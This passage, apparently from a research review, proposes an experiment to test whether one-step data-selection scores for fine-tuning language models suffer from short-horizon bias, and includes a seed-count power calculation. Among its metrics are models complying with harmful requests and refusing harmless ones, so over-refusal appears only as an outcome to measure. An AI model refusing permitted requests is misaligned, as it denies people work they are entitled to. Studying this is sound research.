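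The paper argues that a one-step approximation is enough because the model trains on each problem for only a few updates. This is a reason to trust the estimate for those updates, but their effects can still grow or fade later in training.

### A test that would isolate the horizon

Comparison with random choice cannot alone show whether a method has short-horizon bias. A method that beats random choice might have done better still with a longer horizon, and one that doesn't may be held back by poor coverage, an unsuitable target or a bad estimate. Most of these comparisons also stop at the end of one training stage and report task scores, so they would miss a later loss of safety. Work on longer horizons only partly addresses these problems. Deng and colleagues varied the number of look-ahead steps but had no random baseline, and the published figures on the myopia gap are hard to rely on.

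An experiment could separate the horizon from the other causes as follows:

1. Fix one mixed pool and one target set that includes both ordinary tasks and safety.
2. Score the candidates with horizons of one step, 10 steps, 100 steps and the rest of the run, using the same estimator and the same rule for keeping the selection varied.
3. Train on each selection and on random selections of the same size, with repeated seeds. Give a further random group extra training equal to the computation spent on scoring.
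4. Measure target loss, task performance, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.
5. Fine-tune every model further on the same new data, with no safety examples, and repeat the measurements.

The researchers would also need to check each horizon's scores by removing some examples and retraining. Otherwise, a poor result at 100 steps might only mean that the estimate was bad. If the estimates are accurate and examples selected with longer horizons give lower target loss at the end of the first stage, that would be evidence of short-horizon bias within that stage. If the selections differ only after further fine-tuning, even a score that covers the whole first stage is too short-sighted. If two selections reach the same target loss but differ in safety, that would suggest a problem with the target.

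Such a test would need more seeds than most of these studies used. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. The random draws from OpenHermes had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so detecting a one-point difference would take about 13 runs per method. With the 4.3 points that Su and colleagues measured, even a two-point difference would take about 74. At 13 runs each, four horizons and two random groups would require 78 first-stage runs, not many more than the 60 behind the main results of Reddy and colleagues.
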